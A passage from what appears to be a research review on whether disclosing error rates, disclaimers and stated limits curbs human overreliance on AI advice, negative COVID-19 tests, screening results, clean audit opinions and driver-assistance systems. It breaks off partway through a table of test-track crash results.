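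Nearly all the volunteers in the experiments above were students, working for payment or course credit in a job they had learned that week. Parasuraman and Manzey report the same biases in experts, so inexperience is not the only cause, but it could still change how a limitation statement affects reliance. As Knocton and colleagues point out, novices are worse than trained sonar operators at recognising the aid's errors, and a person who can't recognise errors gains little from knowing how common they are. Trained operators ought to benefit more from being told the same error rate.

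Operators also have a history with the tool. Some will have seen it miss something, like the students who met misses in training. Others will have had years of silent alarms and clean results with no known failure, much like the students whose aid caught ten faults out of ten, but over a far longer run. The experiments with students cannot show how a published failure mode affects an operator with that kind of record.

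## Experiments with AI advice: error rates, stated limits and disclaimers

In newer experiments, people decide whether to use an AI system's advice, such as a diagnosis, a number or a paragraph of text. Several of these experiments include a group that read nothing about the system's errors, so researchers can measure the effect of the disclosure itself. The Berlin studies had no such group. Most of the newer work concerns recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence about passing results, but one series includes an AI that wrongly gives patients the all-clear.

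### Error rates and general warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to play doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each image showed a tissue sample made of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A label above the image gave the AI's verdict, "positive" or "negative". The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, always on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light, so a careful person could notice the pattern. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

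Before they started, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one read that 80% were correct, and one read nothing about its accuracy. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.) On the samples that the AI always got wrong, the groups made these errors:

| What the students read | Errors with the AI's label showing | Errors after the AI was switched off |
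|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Few of these differences are statistically significant. Vicente and Matute split the ten misleading samples into the first five and the last five. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group on the last five. By then the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more often, while those who had read "20% wrong" had not.

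Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but their data don't establish this, because the difference between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance. Judging from the spread of the scores, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 points in the opposite direction to about 18 points in the direction they report. The earlier evidence they review is mixed. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that the wording changed how people used a diagnostic aid. Kim and Song (2020 and 2023) found that people trusted the AI less and accepted less of its advice when they saw either figure than when they saw none, and that it made no difference which one they saw. A maker who already intends to publish a rate can state it as an error rate without disadvantage, but shouldn't expect the wording to make much difference.

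At the end of the session, the uninformed students put the AI's error rate at 22% on average, so a belief that it was perfect does not explain why they followed it. Their estimate was closer to the truth than those of the "20% wrong" group (27%) and the "80% correct" group (35%). Although they may have worked this out only late in the session, the students who made the most errors ended it with a fairly accurate idea of how often the AI failed.

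In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or mistaken recommendations. They also made the AI err on samples with 60% dark cells instead. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning got about 17% of the misleading samples wrong, significantly fewer than the roughly 30% that the others got wrong.

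A third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants and added a group that worked without the AI. This time the warning made no significant difference. Participants who used the AI got 32% of the misleading samples wrong if they had read the warning and 35% if they hadn't, while those without the AI got 4% wrong. The AI helped with one other kind of difficult sample, where the error rate was 13% without it and 3 to 5% with it. Over all 60 samples, though, people with the AI made about twice as many errors as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning.

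The second and third experiments used the same warning, and their results conflict less than they appear to. An average of the two results, weighted by precision, shows a reduction of about 9 percentage points in errors on the misleading samples, with a plausible range from 1 to 16, so the warning probably helps somewhat. But in the only experiment that allows the comparison, people who had read the warning were still eight times as likely to get these samples wrong as people working alone.

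Vicente and Matute also tested whether people keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In the third experiment, once the AI was switched off, participants who had read the warning got 15% of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning protected people. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the protection is uncertain.

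About half of the participants who used the AI had a version whose only errors were labelling diseased samples "negative". Accepting such a label is the same mistake as acting on a safety tool's wrong passing result. In the second experiment, people using this version accepted 24% of the wrong labels if they had no warning and 19% if they had one. Where the AI's errors were false alarms, the figures were 35% and 15%. The warning seems to have done little about wrong all-clears, perhaps because people who are playing a doctor already worry about missing a disease. However, the difference in the warning's effect between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant, and with about 50 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Vicente and Matute add that their volunteers, who were not doctors, may not have regarded a missed disease as worse than a false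 alarm.

Individual scores varied so widely in all three experiments that the averages probably combine a minority who accepted wrong labels most of the time with a majority who rarely did. If so, a warning may work mainly by reducing the number of people who hand the task over to the AI, and much less by making everyone slightly more careful.

### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer like the ones chatbots show beside their answers. They recruited 400 people online. Each answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each of two jars. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

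One group saw the plain advice. Another saw advice that ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw advice with red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth saw arguments for an answer but not the answer itself, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

Bo and colleagues included only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice, because only then does the person have to choose. In the table below, "followed" means switching to the AI's answer on a law question, or moving more than halfway towards its estimate for a jar. The gap is how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer, minus how often they followed advice that would not.

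| What accompanied the advice | Law: followed good advice | Law: followed bad advice | Gap | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 10 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 | 74% | 53% | 21 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 | 45% | 45% | 0 |

People given any of the three additions followed less bad advice than people who saw the plain version, although not all of these reductions were significant. In the jar task, the disclaimer and the highlighting barely changed the difference between how often people ignored bad advice and how often they ignored good advice. That difference disappeared when the answer was left unstated and people had to finish the calculation themselves. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures reduce overreliance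 but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance.

The exception is the disclaimer on the law questions, where people followed more good advice and less bad. It was the easiest of the three interventions to add and took hardly any time to read. Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed, rose from 1.17 to 1.62. If the disclaimer had no effect, the probability of a difference at least that large would be .04 (the *p*-value). The researchers made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for their number. If none of the interventions had worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below .05 would still have been about 46%. Several comparisons reused the same answers, so the real figure is somewhat lower, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on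 it.

In the jar task, people who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the AI's number on average. They were also less likely to adopt it completely, both when it would have helped (39% of cases, compared with 47% without the disclaimer) and when it would not (21%, compared with 32%). Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer keeps its effect, since users may learn to ignore it. Their participants saw it four times in about ten minutes.

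Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice false statements by AI systems. They found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were as ready to take its diagnostic advice as students who did not. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, people who had learned to pay attention to sources became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims written by an AI influenced them as much as before.

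### Why a warning can reduce reliance on right answers too

A general warning can only lower a person's opinion of the whole system. Suppose someone believes an AI is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. By Bayes' rule, they should overrule it only when their own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 19 to 1. If a warning lowers their estimate to 80%, they should overrule it whenever their evidence is stronger than 4 to 1. The new threshold is the same for every answer, so the warning doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong, and they must still judge that from their own evidence.

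In the tissue experiments, anyone who looked carefully could usually tell which colour was more common, so when a warning made people doubt the AI, they mostly corrected its mistakes. On samples where the AI was right, the students who had read "20% wrong" made no more errors than the others. The law questions were much harder. People working alone got 36% of them right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so those who doubted the AI's answer had little basis for choosing a better one.

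A general warning can lower a user's accuracy even if it makes them follow wrong advice less often. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its user would get 60 right alone. After reading such a warning, the user replaces the AI's answers with their own on 30 questions, chosen more or less at random. On average, the AI had 24 of these right and 6 wrong. The user corrects about 4 of the wrong answers but changes about 10 of the right ones to wrong ones, so the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 74. A researcher who counted only how often people followed wrong advice would report a success, because the user now follows about 16 wrong answers instead of 20.

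Now suppose the user has read that the AI does badly on one type of question. There are 30 of these, and the AI gets 15 right. The user again relies on their own judgement for 30 questions, but this time they choose these 30. They correct 9 wrong answers, spoil 6 right ones and finish with 83 correct answers. The user has the same ability and overrules the AI equally often in both cases. The scores differ because the user has moved from blanket caution about everything the AI produces to selective caution where it is likely to be wrong.

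Unlike overruling answers, checking all of them against a reliable source does no harm beyond the time it takes, because people keep the answers that are right. A warning that tells people to verify is therefore safest where they have a quick and accurate way to do so. Where they do not, they can only accept the answer or guess, so a warning that makes them doubt the answer more will lead to more guessing.

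Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which people who read an explicit warning about bias became less likely to trust a fair model. The warning could outweigh what they had seen of the model's performance.

### Stating where or how the AI fails

A description of where the AI fails should work better than a general warning if the problem with a general warning is that it applies to everything. The most direct test is an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review. People worked with an AI on tasks in three fields, with or without short descriptions of the kinds of cases it tended to get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions made people better at detecting errors and relying on the AI appropriately.

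The supporting evidence is thin, and Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising but limited. They found that studies of how people respond to error-prone subjects usually use only one subject, such as medicine. No study in their review compared a risky subject with a safe one. It is therefore unclear whether people who know that an AI invents citations would check its citations but not the rest of its output.

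People may also be unable to use a stated limit, even a precise one. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed a representative UK sample of 418 people a series of 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

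Participants first saw one of five introductions. The shortest contained no example predictions. Three others added two examples each: two high-confidence predictions, two low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The fifth included one of each and also disclosed a limitation by showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a patient's skin could change the prediction a great deal.

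Disclosing the limitation did not make people more wary. Those who saw the disclosure rated their trust in individual predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw the shortest introduction. The two groups also differed on a questionnaire about the system as a whole, but the difference was no longer significant once Ventura and colleagues controlled for factors such as people's general tendency to trust technology.

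Even the difference in case-by-case ratings may have little to do with the limitation, because the people who saw it had also seen two examples that the comparison group had not. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mixture of examples but no limitation. That group's average rating was about 71, which is not detectably different from the 73 among people who saw the limitation. So the experiment gives no good reason to think that disclosing this limitation changed people's ratings in either direction.

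That would not be surprising, because the disclosure gave them nothing to look for. A person who sees one photograph can't tell whether the prediction would have changed if the camera had been tilted. An app could rotate each photograph several times and report whether its prediction stayed the same, which would show users whether the limitation affected that particular result.

Ventura and colleagues report that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI was right more often in some sets than in others. The set explained on average about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's case-by-case trust and the AI's actual performance, and the introduction explained about 3%. The 31% is inflated because the AI's performance differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if every participant had given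 every prediction the same rating. In the ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction a further 5%. People responded only modestly to what they saw, and their ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases.

This study measured only judgements. Nobody had to accept or reject a diagnosis, or decide whether to see a doctor after a low melanoma score, so the results don't show whether the disclosure would have changed either decision.

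### When people have all the information

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 participants made 30 decisions each, ten in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and identifying fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct and saw a new set of ten systems.

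One group saw only the systems' names. Another also saw each system's score on an accuracy test. All the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones, because the test did not reveal that they had learned from poor data. A high score was therefore a passing result with a blind spot, and its value depended on how many bad systems there were, as the formula for residual risk implies:

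| Bad systems among the ten | Systems with a high score | Bad ones among these | Correct answers from a high-scoring system picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% of the answers right on their own, so someone who saw the scores should have delegated when three or six of the systems were bad, and not at all when nine were. People delegated less as the number of bad systems rose, but they adjusted too little. Taken together, participants who saw the scores and those who saw only names delegated about 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine.

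Seeing the accuracy scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but it changed which systems they chose, because they learned to avoid those with low scores. With three bad systems, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten, and with six, about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. People could exercise this selective caution without understanding the systems, since the score appeared next to each choice. But the disclosure was incomplete. When most of the high-scoring systems were bad, participants still delegated far too often, and the scores did not show which of those systems were bad.

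A further group of 30 people saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data behind each system. Nine of the ten systems were bad, but this information made the good one easy to identify. Participants almost never picked a bad system, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time. Making the other decisions themselves cost them an average of 147 of the experiment's coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. The group was small, so the 57.7% is a rough figure.

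Full disclosure did help. When the number of bad systems was the same, people who didn't get it delegated about a third of their decisions, mostly to bad systems. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the remaining underreliance may come from overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or a lingering distrust of AI. Some participants may also have enjoyed the tasks, like the drone operators who looked at the photographs because steering was dull.

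Publishing a tool's blind spots is supposed to help partly by making operators rely on it more elsewhere, as in the example of the locked folders. The participants with full information had good reason to rely on the AI's advice in such cases, but often did not. If operators behave similarly, a good limitation statement may prevent errors inside the blind spot but save less work outside it than it should.

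### Lower trust, unchanged reliance

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest split between trust and behaviour in these experiments. The PaperTrail program lets people ask an AI questions about scientific papers. It breaks each answer into separate claims, links them to evidence in the papers, and marks both the claims it can't support and the relevant points the answer left out. Its warnings apply to individual statements, which is about as specific as disclosure can be.

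Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary version, which only cited its sources, for another. In each task they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word text that an AI had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They rated their trust in the AI at 3.68 on a seven-point scale after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the ordinary version, a statistically significant difference. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the AI's draft remained after editing, on a scale where 1 meant no changes. The scores were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference well within chance.

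Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations. Learning to use PaperTrail may have taken time that people needed for editing, and participants did find it harder to use. Some may have distrusted the AI but trusted PaperTrail to expose the AI's errors. Or PaperTrail may have made some people more trusting and others less, so the changes in their editing cancelled out.

The measure of reliance could also have hidden an effect. A person who finds and corrects two wrong numbers in a 300-word text has relied on it appropriately, but the draft would score almost the same as one that nobody had checked. PaperTrail also marked the AI's answers to participants' questions, not the draft they were editing, so they had to find the corresponding errors in the draft themselves. And 26 participants are too few to rule out a moderate change. The safest reading is that lower trust did not lead to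 visibly heavier editing, but it is unknown whether the editing was better.

Other experiments found different mismatches between trust and behaviour. In Bo and colleagues' study, people who saw the disclaimer gave the AI's numbers less weight but did not rate its advice as less accurate. Those who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate, but in the jar task they moved more than halfway towards the AI's number about as often as people who saw the plain advice. In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, however, people who trusted medical AI more also tended to accept more wrong labels (correlations between .35 and .42).

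Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on an AI to avoid risks. Vicente and Matute mention one such risk, blame. Someone who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong is personally answerable for the mistake, so following the AI can seem safer even to a person who doubts it. A limitation statement doesn't remove that incentive, though an operator might be able to cite it to justify overruling the tool.

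According to Blanchard and colleagues, a disclosure helps only if people suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it, and then act on what they find. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured whether people relied on the answer, but fewer measured suspicion or checking directly, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear which step failed and how to fix it. People who never suspected an error need a more noticeable or more specific warning, while those who were suspicious but didn't check probably understood the warning already and need an easier way to check. In the reviewed experiments, citing sources, which makes checking easier, was among the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations of the AI's reasoning tended to increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

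## Trials of how people read a negative medical test or a clean audit report

A negative medical test and a clean audit report are both passing results, and health authorities and auditors publish their limits. Researchers in medicine and accounting have tested whether explaining these limits stops people from reading a passing result as proof that nothing is wrong. They gave some people the result alone and others the same result with an explanation of its limits.

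### Official wording for a negative COVID-19 test

Doctors call it false reassurance when a negative test makes people feel safer than they should. In autumn 2020, the website of the UK's National Health Service explained COVID-19 swab results without mentioning that the test could be wrong. The equivalent US page hinted at the possibility, and New Zealand's discussed it at length. In *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, Recchia, Schneider and Freeman (2021) tested how people in the UK responded to these texts.

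Their 1,744 participants, whose ages and sexes matched the UK population, read about a man, John, who felt ill. Judging by his symptoms alone, a doctor gave him a 50% chance of having COVID-19. Half of the participants then read that John's swab test was positive, and half that it was negative. Some read nothing more, while others also read one of the three official texts or a version of the UK text in which the researchers also explained why a test can miss an infection. Participants then rated on a slider how far they agreed that John should isolate, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100.

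By the estimate that Recchia and colleagues use, John still had about a 24% chance of being infected after a negative test (the residual risk), so isolating was sensible. These are the answers of the 872 people who read that his test was negative:

| Text | What it says about missed infections | What it says about isolating after a negative test | Completely disagreed that John should isolate | Average agreement |
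|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.0% | 46 |
| UK | Nothing | Not needed, with exceptions, including feeling unwell | 17.4% | 49 |
| UK, modified | Gives reasons for them | Not needed, with exceptions, including any symptoms | 8.9% | 50 |
| US | A negative means "probably" not infected | Nothing specific | 5.1% | 54 |
| New Zealand | Gives reasons for them, at length | Important if a health professional asks | 3.8% | 57 |

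The percentages count only people who put the slider at the very end of the scale, so they undercount those who thought John did not need to isolate. Readers of the UK text were clearly more likely to put the slider there than readers of any other text, but the difference between them and people who read nothing could be due to chance. The New Zealand text did better than no text. Recchia and colleagues had not planned these comparisons. Their planned analysis compared average agreement and found that wording had a small effect.

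The texts did not change people's average estimate of the chance that John was infected. After a negative test, the average was 38%, more cautious than the 24% estimate, although many people chose about 50%, probably to mean "I don't know". The wording mainly affected how many people were certain. Across both test results, 19.8% of those who read the UK text put John's chance of infection at exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 11.8% of those who read nothing and 5.8% of those who read the New Zealand text.

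New Zealand's explanation of missed infections probably helped. More of its readers mentioned doubts about the test result when saying why John should isolate. But the US text did almost as well without such an explanation, and the modified UK text did less well even though it included one.

The wording of the UK texts may also have influenced readers. Both UK versions, which Recchia and colleagues published in full with the trial, contain the words "You do not need to self-isolate if your test is negative", followed by a list of exceptions. One exception applied to John, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed it. Of the people who read either UK version, 13% completely disagreed that John should isolate, compared with about 4% of those who read the US or New Zealand text. People spent an average of two minutes on the modified version, which was the longest text at 613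 words. That is about five words a second, so some people probably did stop early. The texts differed in many other ways too, so the wording is only a plausible explanation.

Participants found the New Zealand text harder to understand, and it left them less sure of their own estimates. It made them more cautious about a negative result but did not noticeably weaken their response to a positive one. Average agreement that John should isolate after a positive test was 85, compared with 88 among people who read nothing.

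All of these answers are about what John, an imaginary man, should do, and participants gave up nothing by saying he should isolate. His 50% chance of infection was also much higher than most people's would have been at the time.

### Instructions and accuracy figures for home tests

Two later trials evaluated new texts for home COVID-19 tests, which miss more infections than laboratory swab tests. One text focused on what to do after the result, and the other on how often the test was wrong.

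Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, asked 338 US adults to imagine being Jamie, an unvaccinated 45-year-old who had taken a home test. In three of the four situations described, Jamie had symptoms, recent contact with an infected person, or both, and the official advice was to quarantine even after a negative result. One group read the test's instructions, as authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. A second read a sheet by the researchers that explained what a result meant in different situations and what to do about it. A third read nothing.

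In *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*, Li, Kalra and colleagues (2024) varied what 226 Australian adults read about a test's accuracy. One group read, in simple language with pictures, that the test detected 52% of infections, a figure from an independent study of people testing themselves. Another group read the manufacturer's figure of 97.1%, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In two of the scenarios, a person with symptoms had been in contact with infected people but tested negative.

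The table shows how many people in each group would not have isolated after a negative test, even though the risk of infection was still high:

| Situation | Researchers' new text | Text supplied with the test | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woloshin and colleagues: three risky situations combined | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Li and colleagues: contact at home | 29% | 38% | 37% |
| Li and colleagues: contact at a dinner party | 37% | 41% | 51% |

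Only the difference between 14% and 33% is clearly larger than chance would produce. The percentages in the two trials are not directly comparable, because Woloshin and colleagues counted only people who would avoid everyone, including their own household, while Li and colleagues also counted people who would still go out to shop or work.

Woloshin and colleagues' sheet did best where the risk was highest. When Jamie had both symptoms and a recent contact, 4% of the sheet's readers would not have quarantined, compared with 36% of those who read the authorised instructions and 21% of those who read nothing. Each of these groups had only 28 people. The sheet's readers also gave a median estimate of 85% for Jamie's chance of infection after the negative test, compared with 20% among readers of the authorised instructions. The better decisions may have come from a better understanding of the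 test, from the instruction to quarantine, or from both.

The trial was also a fairly easy test of the instruction, because success meant choosing what the official advice recommended, and the sheet included that advice and stayed on the screen while participants answered. Woloshin and colleagues say their sheet did not make people more cautious in every situation, but in the one low-risk situation, 22% of its readers would have quarantined unnecessarily, compared with 10% of people who read nothing and 31% of those who read the authorised instructions. With fewer than 30 people in each group, these figures can't show whether the sheet caused needless caution.

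In Li and colleagues' trial, the accuracy figures people read made little difference to their responses. Someone with a 50% chance of infection before a negative test has about a 3% chance afterwards if the manufacturer's figures are right, and about 33% if the independent ones are. (Li and colleagues give 25%, but their figures imply 33%.) Yet responses from people who read the manufacturer's figures and people who read the independent ones differed by only 9 percentage points in one situation and 4 in the other, and the two groups gave similar estimates of the chance of infection. Most people could recall the figure they had read. Of those who read the new text, 64% also understood how many infected people would test positive, compared with 50% of those who read the manufacturer's text. Many people therefore knew how often the test missed infections but did not apply this to the case in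 front of them. The trial was small, though, and could have missed a difference of 20 points.

The new instructions in Woloshin and colleagues' trial improved on the authorised ones by 19 percentage points and on no text by 10. Li and colleagues' text improved on no text by 8 and 13 points. Li and colleagues describe the benefits in the two trials as similar, at 13 and 14 points, but the 14% is the share of people who failed to quarantine after reading the new instructions. Compared with no text, the new instructions did not do visibly better than the accuracy figures. They did better only when compared with the authorised US instructions already supplied with the test, which may have been unusually poor.

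Some people take a test result as final even when the test's description says otherwise. *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2* reports an online experiment in which about 1,200 UK adults read a short description of a coronavirus antibody test. The description said that a person with antibodies had a lower risk of future infection, but 14.5% of participants took the result to mean no risk.

### False reassurance after screening

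Outside these experiments, the best evidence on false reassurance comes from screening programmes, which test people who have no symptoms. *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) reviews nine trials that compared people who had received a negative result with people who had not been screened. The trials included 55 measures of how people rated their risk of disease, how much they worried, how healthy they felt, and whether they smoked, drank, exercised or ate well.

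The review found little evidence of changed behaviour or belief. Most differences were small and few were statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that false reassurance "should not be considered a significant harm of screening", which is stronger than their evidence allows. The studies had a high risk of bias and many of their measures of behaviour were not valid, and such studies can easily miss a real difference.

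A more recent trial did find some reassurance. *Psychological impact of lung cancer screening using a novel antibody blood test* found that people with a negative result had about half the odds of worrying frequently about lung cancer after three months, compared with people who had no test. Some of this reassurance was probably justified, since a negative result does lower the chance of cancer. It would be harmful if it led people to ignore symptoms, but Cooper and colleagues' review did not examine whether it did.

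*The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports interviews with people who had received a negative bowel screening result and later learned that they had bowel cancer. They remembered the result as "an all clear" or as having "passed", and had not questioned it when the letter arrived. They read it this way even though the screening materials had encouraged them to watch for symptoms and seek help between tests. Some participants acknowledged this advice, but only after thinking about it further. The interviews can't show how common this reading is, because people who followed the advice and had an early diagnosis may remember the result differently, and most people with a negative result never develop the disease.

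An earlier review, *False-negative results in screening programmes* (Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues, 2000), examined 6,660 abstracts and found mostly anecdotes about the consequences of missed disease. Only one study, of screening in pregnancy, directly measured the psychological consequences of a false negative. The review recommended giving people full information about what a negative result means, but it also called for research on how best to present the remaining risk. The recommendation was therefore a reasonable guess that nobody had yet properly tested.

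### What a clean audit opinion promises

A clean audit opinion means the auditor judges that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors check only samples of transactions and can miss well-hidden fraud, so a clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence, but not absolute assurance. The opinion also covers only the accounts, and a company with accurate accounts can still be a bad investment.

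Readers often expect more of an audit than it provides, a difference called the expectation gap. In a review of the research, most of it surveys, Quick reports that the most common disagreement is about the detection of fraud. In focus groups, Gray, Turner and colleagues (2011) found that bankers, analysts and private investors frequently misunderstood the term "reasonable assurance". A limitation statement that uses this term may therefore leave them still expecting too much of the audit.

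Better wording could close only part of the expectation gap. Quick identifies three causes: the public may have unreasonable expectations, auditors may fall short of their existing duties, or those duties may demand less than the public can reasonably expect. In the last two cases, readers are right about what an audit should do, and explaining its limits only tells them that they will not get it. ACCA, an international body for accountants, similarly distinguishes a gap in public knowledge from gaps in how auditors perform and how auditing develops. It acknowledges that the expectation gap has not closed despite long discussion in the profession.

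### Experiments with longer audit reports

International Standard on Auditing 700 requires an auditor's report to explain what the auditor and the company's managers are each responsible for. Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, tested whether these explanations help. German auditors and users of financial statements read a summary of a company's accounts, followed by either the full report or only the auditor's opinion. They then judged the responsibilities of auditors and managers and the reliability of the accounts.

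The explanations did not narrow the disagreement between auditors and users about the auditor's responsibilities. Gold and colleagues suggest that users may learn enough from the opinion alone. Another possibility is that readers pay little attention to the explanations because they are nearly the same in every report. In Carcello's (2012) survey of more than 300 knowledgeable users, 91% said they did not read the standard audit report. Participants in an experiment are given the report to read, so the explanations probably have even less effect in practice.

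Since then, regulators have required many auditors to add information about the particular company, mainly a description of the most difficult parts of the audit, which the US rules call critical audit matters. These might include estimating the value of a company's patents. Such a description is closer to a named failure condition, because readers learn from it which figures deserve less confidence. Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020) found in experiments that readers had less confidence in the part of the accounts that the auditor had singled out.

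That result is more encouraging than the one from 2012, but it concerns a different question. *Bank Directors' Perceptions of Expanded Auditor's Reports* distinguishes the expectation gap from an information gap, which is the difference between what users need to know to make decisions and what companies and auditors publish. A note about patents gives readers information they lacked, but they could take it into account and still believe that auditors search for every fraud.

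### Advice on what to do and descriptions of limits

The medical and accounting studies can't show whether a text works better when it tells readers what to do next than when it describes the limits of a procedure. The audit explanations described limits and had little effect, while Woloshin and colleagues' instructions did well against the authorised text. But the accounting researchers measured opinions about responsibilities, whereas the medical researchers measured a decision. The instructions also came with an explanation of the test, and nobody tried them without that explanation.

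The closest comparison within a single trial is between the two UK texts about John. Both told people with symptoms to stay at home, but the modified text also explained why tests can miss infections. The modified text roughly halved the share who completely disagreed that John should isolate, from 17.4% to 8.9%, but barely changed average agreement. This suggests that describing a test's limits can remove some misplaced certainty even when the text already includes instructions. However, the modified text also moved the exception for symptoms to the top of its list, which could also explain the drop.

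People can follow instructions without doing any calculation, which is an advantage because many of Li and colleagues' participants did not apply the accuracy figure they had read. But whoever writes an instruction has to know what the reader should do. "Stay at home if you have symptoms" suits nearly everyone with a negative COVID-19 test. No single instruction would suit every reader of an auditor's report, because a bank deciding on a loan and a shareholder deciding whether to sell need to make different checks.

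A trial could separate the effects of the two kinds of wording by giving people a negative result with a description of its limits, an instruction, both or neither, in texts of similar length. It would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 24% to 14% in the share who fail to isolate. Woloshin and colleagues had about 85 in each group for their risky situations, and Li and colleagues had 75.

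## Deployed tools whose limits were published: driver assistance, facial recognition and text detectors

Driver-assistance systems, facial recognition software and detectors of AI-written text all came with published limits, so their history gives some idea of what publishing limits achieves outside trials. In a trial, a researcher gives participants the limitation statement, and they usually act on it within the hour. Drivers, police officers and teachers may have read it months earlier in a manual or a policy, or may never have seen it.

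### Drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it

A driver-assistance system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when necessary. The system also looks for obstacles, so when the car neither brakes nor sounds a warning, the driver may treat that as a passing result and conclude that the road is clear or that the car will deal with whatever is ahead.

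*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom encountered an obstacle that the car would not respond to. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses those 76 drives in more detail.

Before setting off, the drivers learned that they had to supervise the car continuously and that it could not handle some hazards, such as potholes and objects in the lane. Sixteen drivers read this in written instructions, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training. They then followed another car around a Swedish test track for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated highly reliable automation. Anyone who looked away too much received a reminder, and 30 of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

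At the end, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary inflatable dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle for a few seconds earlier, as they came over a crest. Their own car did not brake or warn them.

| Obstacle | Hands on the wheel required? | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No | 15 | 3 (20%) |
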